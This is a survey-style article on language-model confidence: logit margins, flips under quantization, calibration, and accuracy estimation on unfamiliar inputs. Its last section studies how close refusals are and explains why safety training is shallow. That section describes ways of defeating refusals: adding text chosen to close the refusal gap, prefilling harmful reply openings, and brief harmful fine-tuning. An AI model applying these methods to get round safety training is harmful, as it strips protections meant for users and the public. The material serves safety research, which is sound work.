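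*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) instead changed the gap between a model's top two tokens, using extra training that penalized small gaps. Token flips caused by batch size, the number of requests the server handles together, fell by 35%. The share of replies that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The flips that remained had the same median gap as before, 0.125. This fits the noise model well, since the training produced fewer near ties but the remaining ones could still flip. It is also stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the gaps themselves, although the training may have changed other things too.

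Ordinary numerical noise also adds to the flips in a compression test. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that restarting a server or changing the software or batch size flipped up to 0.92% of decisions with no quantization between the two runs. Quantizing to 4 bits flipped 3.5% to 5.8%. An 8-bit format flipped about 1%, so someone relying on a single comparison could easily mistake the effect of a restart for an effect of compression.

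### What a flip produces

If the runner-up usually wins when a choice flips, it can help predict the new answer as well as how likely a flip is. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) examined this in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Quantization mostly made the agents repeat mistakes that the original models made occasionally, such as calling a tool that didn't exist. Failure frequencies before and after quantization had a correlation of 0.97, and only 0.18% of the failures were new. A developer who finds a bad action in second place, or sees it once in many runs, should therefore expect quantization to make that action more common.

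The runner-up is less informative when the perturbation is large. Felicio found that as the perturbation grew, flips in which a third token overtook the leader increased faster than swaps between the top two.

Many flips have little effect, like the swap of "I" for "Sorry". Shewale and colleagues had a reward model and its quantized copy choose the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems. The two models chose different solutions for 50.3% of the problems, but the final answer differed for only 4.5%.

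Some near ties decide the answer. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the original and quantized versions of a diffusion model had both written the line "Number of children = 23786 - 8417 - 9092". The original then left a blank line and subtracted one number at a time, reaching the correct answer of 6,277. In the quantized version, there was a near tie over which blank to fill first (0.66 against 0.62), and the model put an equals sign further along the next line. It then had to add 8,417 and 9,092 without writing out the sum, got the addition wrong, and answered 7,277.

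To find out whether such choices caused the wrong answers, Xu and colleagues reran the quantized models and replaced only their low-confidence choices with the original model's. In one model, they also replaced the first choice in each block of text. The replacements corrected 30 of the 33 answers that quantization had broken in one model and 32 of 36 in the other. The quantized models still made all the other choices, so the replaced choices accounted for nearly all of these errors.

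### Where the predictions fail

The noise model's predictions are worst for some judges. A judge is a chat model that picks the better of two responses, and its margin is the difference between the logits for "A" and "B". Shewale and colleagues tested three judges with two quantizers each. In two of the six cases, the formula predicted too few flips. In one, it was only slightly low, predicting 4.3% when 4.8% flipped. In the other, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, and 37.6% did. Some of those flips had margins of 3 to 5 noise units. At a margin of 3 units, bell-curve noise should flip about one decision in 740.

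One possible reason is that quantization can also shrink large margins, while the formula assumes that the noise is independent of the margin. If a large margin shrinks almost to zero, modest noise can flip the answer. The same quantizer shrank margins by about 40% in the smallest reward model. However, adding shrinkage to the formula improved its predictions in only 17 of the 30 reward-model cases, so shrinkage is at best a partial explanation.

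For reward models, by contrast, the formula predicted too many flips in all 30 cases, usually by 20% to 45%. A developer who wants to know how many decisions will flip would do better to compress the model and count the flips on a sample of problems. With 200 benchmark problems for calibration, the flip rate on those problems differed from the rate on the remaining problems by 0.99 percentage points on average, compared with 2.35 for the formula's prediction. The margin is useful for ranking decisions by how likely they are to flip, which the count can't do. The bell curve doesn't improve that ranking, because any formula in which flips become rarer as the margin grows puts the decisions in the same order.

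A developer also can't tell from margins whether the flips will do harm. Shewale and colleagues asked reward models to compare correct maths solutions with wrong but persuasive ones. One quantizer caused 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones across four models. Another caused 13 harmful flips and 41 helpful ones in a second family of models, making them harder to fool.

Confident answers sometimes flip too. In the 9-billion-parameter model tested by Blagojevich and Sunderland, a 4-bit format flipped 11 of the 18,125 answers (0.06%) to which the original model gave a probability of at least 0.9. In the 27-billion-parameter model, it flipped 28 of 19,233 (0.15%). The most confident answer to flip in the smaller model had a probability of 0.969, which implies a logit margin of at least 3.4. Flip rates this low can be ignored for many purposes, but not by a developer who needs a harmful answer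 to occur less than once in 10,000 requests and hoped to check only the uncertain cases.

Removing layers from a network breaks the formula in a different way. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a question with several options and returns a probability for each. They fitted a straight line relating margins before and after compression, plus random noise, and used it to predict flips on other questions. For rounding, the prediction was within 1.3 percentage points. For layer removal it was far too high:

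| Change | Predicted flips | Observed flips | AUROC of the original margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | 4.2% | 5.4% | 0.91 |
| Removing 4 of 28 layers | 7.6% | 0.4% | 0.98 |
| Removing 8 of 28 layers | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.91 |

Removing eight layers cut most margins to about a tenth of their size but left the top option unchanged on nearly every question. The cause is probably the kind of rescaling described in the last section. The few answers that flipped still tended to be those with small original margins.

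That ranking weakens as the damage grows. With rounding, the AUROC fell from 0.99 at 8 bits to 0.78 at 3 bits. When Khan and Tiwari removed a quarter of the model's attention heads, 27.4% of decisions flipped and the AUROC was 0.72. The noise model predicts a decline, because noise that is large compared with most gaps can also flip decisions with wide gaps.

Refusals have had less testing than maths answers or reward scores. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) applies the same reasoning to refusals in models that store their intermediate results for earlier tokens at low precision. A refusal has less than a 5% chance of flipping if its margin is more than 1.65 times the noise, and more than a 25% chance if its margin is below 0.67 times the noise. These figures follow from the bell curve, so they depend on refusal margins behaving like the margins for maths answers and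 reward scores, and the paper's evidence for that is indirect.

### The same noise on unfamiliar questions

Compression tests can also show how flip rates vary with the type of question. Khan and Tiwari gave Laya 800 questions from public benchmarks that were very unlike its training data. Only 4% of its margins on familiar questions were below 1, compared with 59% on the new ones. The same 4-bit rounding flipped 4.3% of the answers to familiar questions and 21.4% of the answers to new ones. The noise model predicts most of that increase, because so many more margins are near zero. A flip rate measured on familiar questions can therefore be several times too low for new ones, but a developer can anticipate this by measuring margins on the new questions, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

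The ranking was also worse on the benchmarks. For the model with eight layers removed, the margin's AUROC was 0.81 there, compared with 0.90 on familiar questions.

The size of the noise may carry over between datasets better than the flip rate does. Shewale and colleagues measured the noise on their benchmark and combined it with the original models' margins on the persuasive wrong solutions to forecast the flip rate there. These forecasts were off by 0.59 percentage points on average, compared with 3.40 for forecasts that assumed the benchmark's flip rate. When they used the persuasive wrong solutions to forecast the benchmark's flip rate, the errors were 1.10 and 3.40 points. This is only two datasets, but the result suggests that a developer could reuse a noise measurement as long as the margins come from the new inputs.

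In all of these tests, the researchers measured the margin on the same input whose answer later flipped. Rewording a prompt is a different kind of change because it can shift every gap in the same direction. Suppose a refusal leads by 3 and the noise has σ = 0.5, so compression would flip it about once in 100,000 times. If a family of rewordings lowers the gap by 2 on average and adds the same noise, the chance of a flip rises to 8%. That average shift can't be estimated from the original margin, and people writing jailbreaks search for the wording that makes it largest.

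## Confidence as a predictor of error, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An answer can be wrong without flipping. For example, a chat model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia on every run, even after compression. Researchers can count flips by comparing a model's answers across runs or before and after compression, but to find errors they need an outside reference, such as an answer key. A model's scores can help predict errors only if it tends to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

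Most tests of whether a model's scores predict its failures use maths, science and trivia questions, because these are easy to grade. These tests are the most thorough so far, but their results don't carry over directly to harmful replies.

### Three scores that can disagree

The simplest confidence score is the top probability, the probability of the chosen option. The top-two margin subtracts the runner-up's probability from it. Entropy, −Σ p log p, uses every option. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and highest when all the options are equally likely. Here are the three scores for two made-up multiple-choice questions:

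| | A | B | C | D | Top probability | Top-two margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Question 2 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 1.28 |

The model is more confident on question 1 when confidence is measured by top probability or entropy, but much more confident on question 2 when it is measured by the margin. Compression noise would flip the answer to question 1 far more easily, so the margin predicts flips better. But if the probabilities are accurate, the answer to question 1 is slightly more likely to be right (50% against 46%), so the top probability predicts errors better.

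All three scores can indicate doubt when the model's probability is only split between wordings of the same answer, as with "I" and "Sorry" in the earlier refusal example. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an opinion question on which a small model spread its probability over many phrasings of the same view. Semantic entropy avoids the problem by sampling several replies, grouping them by meaning and calculating the entropy of the groups. The drawback is that the model has to answer each question several times.

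### Calibration and selective answering

A model is calibrated if its answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of how far it falls short is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

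calibration error = Σ (n(b)/N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 0.9 confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 answers with 0.6 confidence, of which 55% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

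A model's confidence scores can have low calibration error and still not help identify its errors. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always has 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) describes the opposite case, a model with 0.9 confidence in every right answer and 0.8 in every wrong one. Its confidence is badly calibrated but separates right from wrong perfectly, so its AUROC is 1.

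The difference matters for selective answering, in which a model answers only when its score is above a threshold. If the model is calibrated, a developer can set the threshold at 0.95 and expect at most 5% of its answers to be wrong. The developer needs some graded examples to find the right threshold if the scores only rank answers well.

Plaut and colleagues found that 20 graded examples were enough to be useful. They gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right is worth giving if p − c(1 − p) is positive, or equivalently if p exceeds c/(1 + c). This threshold is one half when c = 1 and two thirds when c = 2. Abstaining on low confidence scores raised total points substantially for both values of c.

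### How well the scores find wrong answers

Plaut and colleagues tested how well the top probability predicts errors, using 14 chat models and five multiple-choice datasets. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B (barely better than guessing) to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. Models that answered more questions correctly also had higher AUROCs (a correlation of 0.83), but they were not clearly better calibrated (−0.21). This suggests that errors become easier to detect as models improve, even if the probabilities remain unreliable.

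The models in that test answered immediately, whereas many current models reason at length first. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) shows why this makes the final answer's probability less useful. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning for a different label, the model switched to that label and still gave it a probability very close to 1. The final token only repeated the conclusion of the preceding text. A wide margin at that token is therefore little evidence that the answer is right, and we have to look for any real uncertainty earlier in the reasoning.

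In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) recorded the probabilities of the top 20 tokens at every step, the most that commercial services provide, while models of 3 to 20 billion parameters worked through maths and science problems. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from two of the models. MATH contains harder problems than GSM8K, a set of school maths questions.

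| Score for the whole reply | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH | Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | GPT-OSS 20B, MATH | GPT-OSS 20B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Highest entropy at any token | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Mean entropy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Average improbability of the written tokens | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The last row is the average negative log-probability, which is high when a model writes tokens to which it assigned low probability. It works moderately well for Phi-3.5-mini, but its AUROC for GPT-OSS is below 0.5, which means that wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. A developer who chose this score because it worked on Phi-3.5-mini would therefore tend to trust GPT-OSS's wrong answers more than its right ones. Total entropy does best here, but it grows with the length of a reply, so part of its success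 may come from models writing more on problems they get wrong.

Results for a very small model are weaker. For Llama-3.2-1B, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.62 for the probability of the whole answer and 0.58 for mean token entropy. Semantic entropy reached 0.77 in one test but only 0.54 in another. In the first test, it ranked answers fairly well, but its calibration error of 0.45 made it useless as a probability.

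The scores may also be insensitive to the answer itself. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested ten confidence methods on 11 models. Most gave similar scores when only the wording of the answer changed, as they should, but the scores also barely changed when its meaning did. Such a score can still get a good AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones. It would be much less useful for deciding between two different answers to the same question, as comparing a top choice with its runner-up requires.

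### What post-training does to confidence

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then use post-training to turn it into a chat model that follows instructions. In 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* found that post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse. Calibration still differed a lot among the chat models of that time. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability.

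Developers now rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from open models.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of why base models are calibrated. Pre-training penalizes a model according to how little probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose that on some set of questions the model puts 70% of its probability on answers that share one meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of all those answers would reduce the penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such correction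 would reduce the penalty. If the correction is easy to learn, pre-training should already have made it.

Calibration is easy to learn only if the network can predict, before writing the first token, how likely its reply is to end up with each meaning. This is plausible when the question asks for a capital city, but not when it requires a long calculation. The argument also depends on how pre-training penalizes overconfidence. Training that rewards preferred or correct answers doesn't penalize it in the same way, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after such training.

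Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 50 replies, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many chat models were overconfident.

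In one comparison of post-training stages, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was still fairly well calibrated after training on example replies, which uses the same kind of penalty as pre-training, but its calibration became much worse after training on preferences between replies. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), however, found that training on example replies alone made open models overconfident on MMLU. Label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct token slightly below 100%, reduced the overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy.

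Long reasoning can make a model underconfident or overconfident. Base models that reasoned through school maths problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a small plurality of the samples. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found mostly overconfidence in the models it tested, with calibration errors above 0.3 on maths. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, a standard way to train reasoning models, made the tested models more overconfident.

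Some of this damage can be repaired. Temperature scaling picks the temperature at which the probabilities best fit a set of graded answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM Is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses the model's pre-trained version as the reference, so it needs no graded answers. Plaut and colleagues conclude that post-training distorts the information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it, which is why such repairs can work.

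After post-training, a runner-up with a probability of 2% still has a 2% chance of being sampled at temperature 1, but that number is no longer a reliable estimate of its chance of being correct.

### Calibration on unfamiliar inputs

A model that is calibrated on one set of questions can be badly calibrated on another. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) showed this early on with image, text and advertising data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the damage increased. The table gives the median and 75th percentile of calibration error across the damaged datasets.

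| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain top probability | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped on mildly damaged images but much less on severely damaged ones, because one temperature fitted to clean images can't correct for changes that those images don't contain. On the advertising data, it gave worse probabilities than no correction. Averaging ten separately trained networks performed best in most of the tests, presumably because the networks make different mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Most methods still gave confident predictions when networks trained on handwritten digits were given images that weren't digits.

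Later tests on language models also found that calibration can fail to carry over to unfamiliar inputs. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated reasoning models on maths problems in some languages and tested them in others. In the new languages, token probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.14, compared with 0.08 for a method that learns from whether a model's sampled answers agree. A variant that combined agreement with token probabilities did well on familiar problems, but was worse than raw token probabilities when calibrated on one maths dataset and tested on another. By contrast, *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to give confidence estimates on maths problems, and the improvement in calibration carried over to science and trivia questions.

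Complicated methods can lose more accuracy than simple ones when the inputs change. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) compared average token log-probability, which needs no training, with estimators trained to predict whether a model would answer a query correctly. Log-probability did at least as well on familiar queries and much better on unfamiliar ones. The trained estimators had learned which kinds of query were easy, and this didn't transfer to unfamiliar queries. But average log-probability also ranked GPT-OSS's answers backwards, so it still needs to be tested on each model.

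### Predicting accuracy without labels

A developer often has graded answers to familiar questions and many ungraded answers to new ones. Several methods use the model's confidence scores on the new answers to estimate how many are right.

The simplest way to estimate a model's accuracy on new questions is to use its average confidence. If its average top probability on those questions is 0.85, the estimate is 85% accuracy. This estimate is right if the model is calibrated on the new questions and too high if it is overconfident. Another method, difference of confidences, starts from the model's known accuracy on familiar questions and subtracts the fall in average confidence. If a model was 90% accurate on familiar questions and its average confidence falls from 0.96 to 0.91 on new ones, the estimate is 85%. This corrects for overconfidence that is the same on both sets of questions.

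Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed Average Thresholded Confidence, or ATC, which counts low scores instead of averaging them:

1. Grade the model's answers to familiar questions. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 are wrong, or 10%.
2. Sort those answers by confidence and choose the threshold that has exactly 10% of them below it.
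3. Apply the same threshold to the new answers. If 18% fall below it, predict that 18% are wrong and 82% are right.

Some of the 100 wrong answers may lie above the threshold, with an equal number of right answers below it. For example, if 60 of the 100 answers below the threshold are wrong and 40 are right, another 40 wrong answers lie above it, and the two groups of 40 cancel out. ATC gives the correct accuracy on new data exactly when these two groups are still the same size. If the new questions add more high-confidence wrong answers than low-confidence right answers, the estimate is too high.

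Another approach trains two models separately on the same data and estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which they disagree. This fails when the models agree on wrong answers.

Garg and colleagues compared these methods on images and text. The table gives the average error of each accuracy estimate in percentage points, after temperature scaling on familiar data. ATC here uses the top probability. Living-17 is a set of animal photographs whose new images can show subtypes missing from the training data, such as a different breed of dog.

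| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Two-model disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, damaged images | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living-17, known subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

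ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but its error on new subtypes was more than three times its error on known ones. An estimate of 82% accuracy is not much help to someone deciding whether to deploy a model if the true figure could easily be 68%.

Agreement between models can predict accuracy better when researchers use it to fit a line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) builds on the finding that, across many models, accuracy on new data is often linearly related to accuracy on familiar data. Agreement between pairs of models tends to follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so researchers can fit the line to agreement and use it to convert a model's accuracy on familiar data into an estimate for the new data. The pattern held for language models fine-tuned to answer questions, even when they came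 from different base models.

On damaged CIFAR-10 images, these estimates were off by 5.4% of the true value on average, compared with 6.9% for ATC and 11.9% for difference of confidences. On damaged ImageNet images, the figures were 15.0%, 15.9% and 13.4%, so difference of confidences went from the least accurate of the three to the most accurate. Both comparisons left out types of damage for which agreement didn't follow a line. This restriction is fair because a developer can check for the line without labels, but it means the method sometimes gives no estimate.

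### Why no method works for every shift

Suppose a model answers questions about who holds various public offices, and then there is an election. Users ask the same questions and the model gives the same answers with the same confidence, but many of the answers are now wrong. Every method described above returns the same estimate as before the election, because nothing it uses has changed.

Garg and colleagues proved more generally that no one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new inputs without assuming something about how the data has changed, even with complete knowledge of the familiar data, including the answers, and of the new inputs. The assumption must be strong enough to determine how the correct answers depend on the new inputs, so estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

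The next example shows how two reasonable assumptions can give different answers. A simple filter marks a request as harmful if it names a chemical. Half of all requests are harmful. Of the harmful requests, 90% name a chemical, as do 30% of the harmless ones, so the filter is right 80% of the time and flags 60% of requests. A month later, it flags 78%. There are at least two possible explanations:

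- **More requests are harmful.** If harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before, 80% of requests must now be harmful for the filter to flag 78%. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 86%.
- **More people are asking about chemicals.** If a request that names a chemical is as likely to be harmful as before (75%), and one that doesn't is as likely to be harmless as before (87.5%), the filter's accuracy is 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875, or about 78%.

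The ungraded data are identical in both cases, but accuracy has risen in one and fallen in the other. Statisticians call the first kind of change label shift and the second covariate shift. Under either assumption, a developer can calculate the new accuracy by reweighting the old graded cases. The developer needs outside knowledge or some new labels to choose between the two assumptions.

Covariate shift also requires that the new inputs be of kinds that already occurred in the familiar data. A jailbreak in a new style violates this condition, because the familiar data contains no cases of that style to reweight.

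ATC's assumption is harder to relate to real data. Garg and colleagues proved that ATC works in a simplified problem where a classifier relies partly on a feature that is always informative and partly on one that is only correlated with the answer. ATC estimates accuracy correctly however much that correlation changes, but its estimate is too high if the informative feature's values cover a narrower range in the new data. A developer looking at real text has no direct way to tell which situation applies.

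### Accuracy estimates for language models

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested ATC on nine language models and ten maths and science benchmarks. They set the threshold on one to four benchmarks and predicted accuracy on the rest, repeating this for each of 17 confidence scores. The best score was the highest entropy at any token, which had a median error of 8 percentage points, compared with 17 for average log-probability.

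An error of 8 points is as large as the fall from 90% to 82% in the ATC example, so ATC could easily miss such a fall. An 8-point error is also about the median error a developer would get by grading a random sample of 10 to 20 of the new answers. ATC is therefore a poor substitute for grading when a developer has one new dataset to assess. It makes more sense for a service that monitors hundreds of topics, where grading even 20 answers per topic every week would be expensive.

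Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also trained a small classifier on several entropy statistics at once. When they trained it on one very easy and one very hard benchmark, its average error ranged from 3 points for Phi-3.5-mini to 15 for GPT-OSS 20B. The choice of training data mattered more than the design of the classifier. Across their designs, median errors were 20 to 27 points, depending on the model, with one training benchmark and 6 to 16 with four. Training sets that were mostly easy or mostly hard gave worse estimates than sets of medium difficulty, probably because the classifier needs many examples of both successes and failures.

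The accuracy of these group estimates was almost unrelated to how well the same classifier identified individual wrong answers. Some group estimates were accurate even though the classifier was close to guessing on single answers. For example, if a classifier gives every answer in a group a 60% chance of being right, and 60% are right, its group estimate is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5. A developer can therefore learn from confidence scores that a model is doing badly on a new topic without learning which of its answers to reject.

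The estimates were less reliable for open-ended conversation. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro had GPT-5.4-Mini grade replies to real user requests in 11 categories, then predicted the average grade in each category from entropy. For four of the nine models, the correlation between predicted and actual grades was between 0.79 and 0.91. For the other five, it ranged from −0.22 to 0.54 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Total entropy was one of the best scores on maths, but it was nearly useless on conversation, even for Phi-3.5-mini, the model with the strongest overall result. Good performance on exam questions is therefore weak evidence that a score will work on ordinary conversations.

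### Confident errors

Some wrong answers have high confidence on every score. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) studied questions that a model could answer correctly but got wrong after a trivial change to the prompt. In one setting with a Mistral model, about 20% of these errors had a probability above 0.5, the study's threshold for certainty. Confident errors also occurred in larger models and in chat models, and the study found that noise could not explain them. *HACK* (2025) measured the same kind of error across several models, prompts and certainty scores, and found that 9% to 43% of the errors had high certainty.

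In these errors, the right answer is not a close runner-up, and compression probably won't flip the choice. Sampling the model again may not help either. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a small model's sampled answers to a maths question agreed on the same wrong answer, so semantic entropy was low, although the network's internal state showed signs of uncertainty. Someone with access to that internal state might have caught the error, but a user who could see only the output probabilities would not have.

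Confident errors limit what selective answering can achieve. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 20 of those errors are above the confidence threshold. Abstaining below the threshold removes the other 80, but measuring the margins more precisely won't remove the remaining 20. Raising the threshold might catch a few of them, but it would also reject many more right answers.

Even a perfectly calibrated model would get about 10,000 answers wrong out of a million given with 99% confidence. Calibration error is an average, so it can be very low even when the model does badly on a rare type of question. To find these failures, a developer has to grade some of the confident answers as well as the doubtful ones, and include slightly reworded versions of questions that the model normally gets right.

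## How close a refusal was, and margins as alarms

When a model refuses a harmful request, its reply is acceptable, but it is still useful to know how easily the model could have complied. The obvious measure is the behaviour margin between refusing and complying. Several groups have also tried to use this margin as an alarm on live requests.

### The gap at the first token

*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) defines the refusal–affirmation logit gap at the first token of the reply as the highest logit among tokens that open refusals minus the highest logit among tokens that open compliant replies. This gap is the behaviour margin for greedy decoding, which was 3.0 in the three-token example from the first section.

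They gave 520 harmful prompts to the base and chat versions of three small models, using the same chat formatting for both versions.

| Model | Median gap, base version | Median gap, chat version | Mean increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.8 | 12.7 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2.4 | 14.8 | 11.6 |

The chat version had the wider gap on 97.5% to 99.8% of prompts, depending on the model. The two versions differ in all of their post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

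At temperature 1, a gap of 1.5 makes the best refusal token about 4.5 times as probable as the best compliant one, and a gap of 12.7 makes it about 330,000 times as probable. As with other margins, the larger gap doesn't necessarily mean that Llama's refusals are harder to overturn by changing the prompt. Li and Liu also warn that the gap depends on the token lists and on how each model splits text into tokens, and so advise against comparing gaps across models that split text differently.

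Adding text chosen to close the gap often made the models comply. Text that closed more of the gap also tended to produce more compliance, but this is partly a result of the method, which picks text for its effect on the gap. The same pattern held for random text and for a stock affirmative phrase, which is better evidence because neither was optimised to close the gap. But these results don't show that the refusals with the smallest gaps are the ones that fail later.

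The probability of a single refusal phrase is a mediocre guide to which prompts a model refuses. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scored refusals in Llama 3.2 3B by the log-probability of "I can't" at the start of the reply, and compared the scores with labelled replies. The phrase accounted for about 88% of the refusals, but the score's AUROC was only 0.764. One likely reason is that the score leaves out the probability of compliant openings. When a prompt allows many possible openings, each one is less probable, including "I can't", whether or not the model is closer to complying.

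The probability of a refusal can also change a lot without the model refusing in any reply. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) compared original and rewritten versions of 658 prompts on the same model, using only rewrites that produced no detected refusal. The rewrites still raised the log-probability of the sentence "I can't fulfill that request." from −24.5 to −8.4, or roughly from one chance in 44 billion to one in 4,300, and it rose in 99.7% of the pairs. The probability that the reply would open with "I" rose to about one in four, far above the probability of the full sentence, so "I" is a poor sign of refusal on its own, as the paper notes.

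Scoring whole replies avoids the dependence on one token. Tang, Pitis and McIlraith, in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, write one safe reply and one violating reply to a request, compute the model's average log-probability per token for each, and subtract:

M = log p(safe reply)/length − log p(violating reply)/length

For a request to confirm the last four digits of a client's social security number, the safe reply declines and the violating one gives four digits. Removing an instruction that stressed urgency and reinforcing the privacy rules raised M, the safe reply's margin over the violating one, by 14.4. The experiments are preliminary and cover one billion-parameter model and five scenarios. M also depends on which two replies are compared, so it could be misleadingly large if the violating reply is worded in a way the model would never use.

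### Safety training that fades after the first few words

The first token is a reasonable place to measure refusals in the models that Li and Liu tested. Under greedy decoding, between 92.1% and 98.8% of replies to the harmful prompts began with a token on Li and Liu's refusal list. But safety training also has much of its effect on the first token, which makes the measurement less reassuring.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested base models, which had no safety training. Base Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, and base Gemma to 85.4%. When the researchers started each reply with the first words of a refusal, such as "I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1–16.4% for Llama and 1.0–14.1% for Gemma, depending on the words. Text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, and base models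 learn this from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore make a model look much safer by changing little more than its opening words.

To see whether real safety training had done this, they compared chat models with their base versions at each token of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same in Llama 3.1 8B in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical, fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

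A model can therefore refuse with a wide first-token gap and still comply if its reply opens differently. When Qi and colleagues began the reply with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. Sampling can have a similar effect without an attacker if it draws a compliant opening. The gap also applies only to the exact weights on which it was measured. Six steps of further training on 100 harmful examples raised the harmful reply rate of Llama 2 7B Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most.

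Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how models are trained. People who write example replies have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that training would penalise. Bach and colleagues add that early tokens get a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction in the reply.

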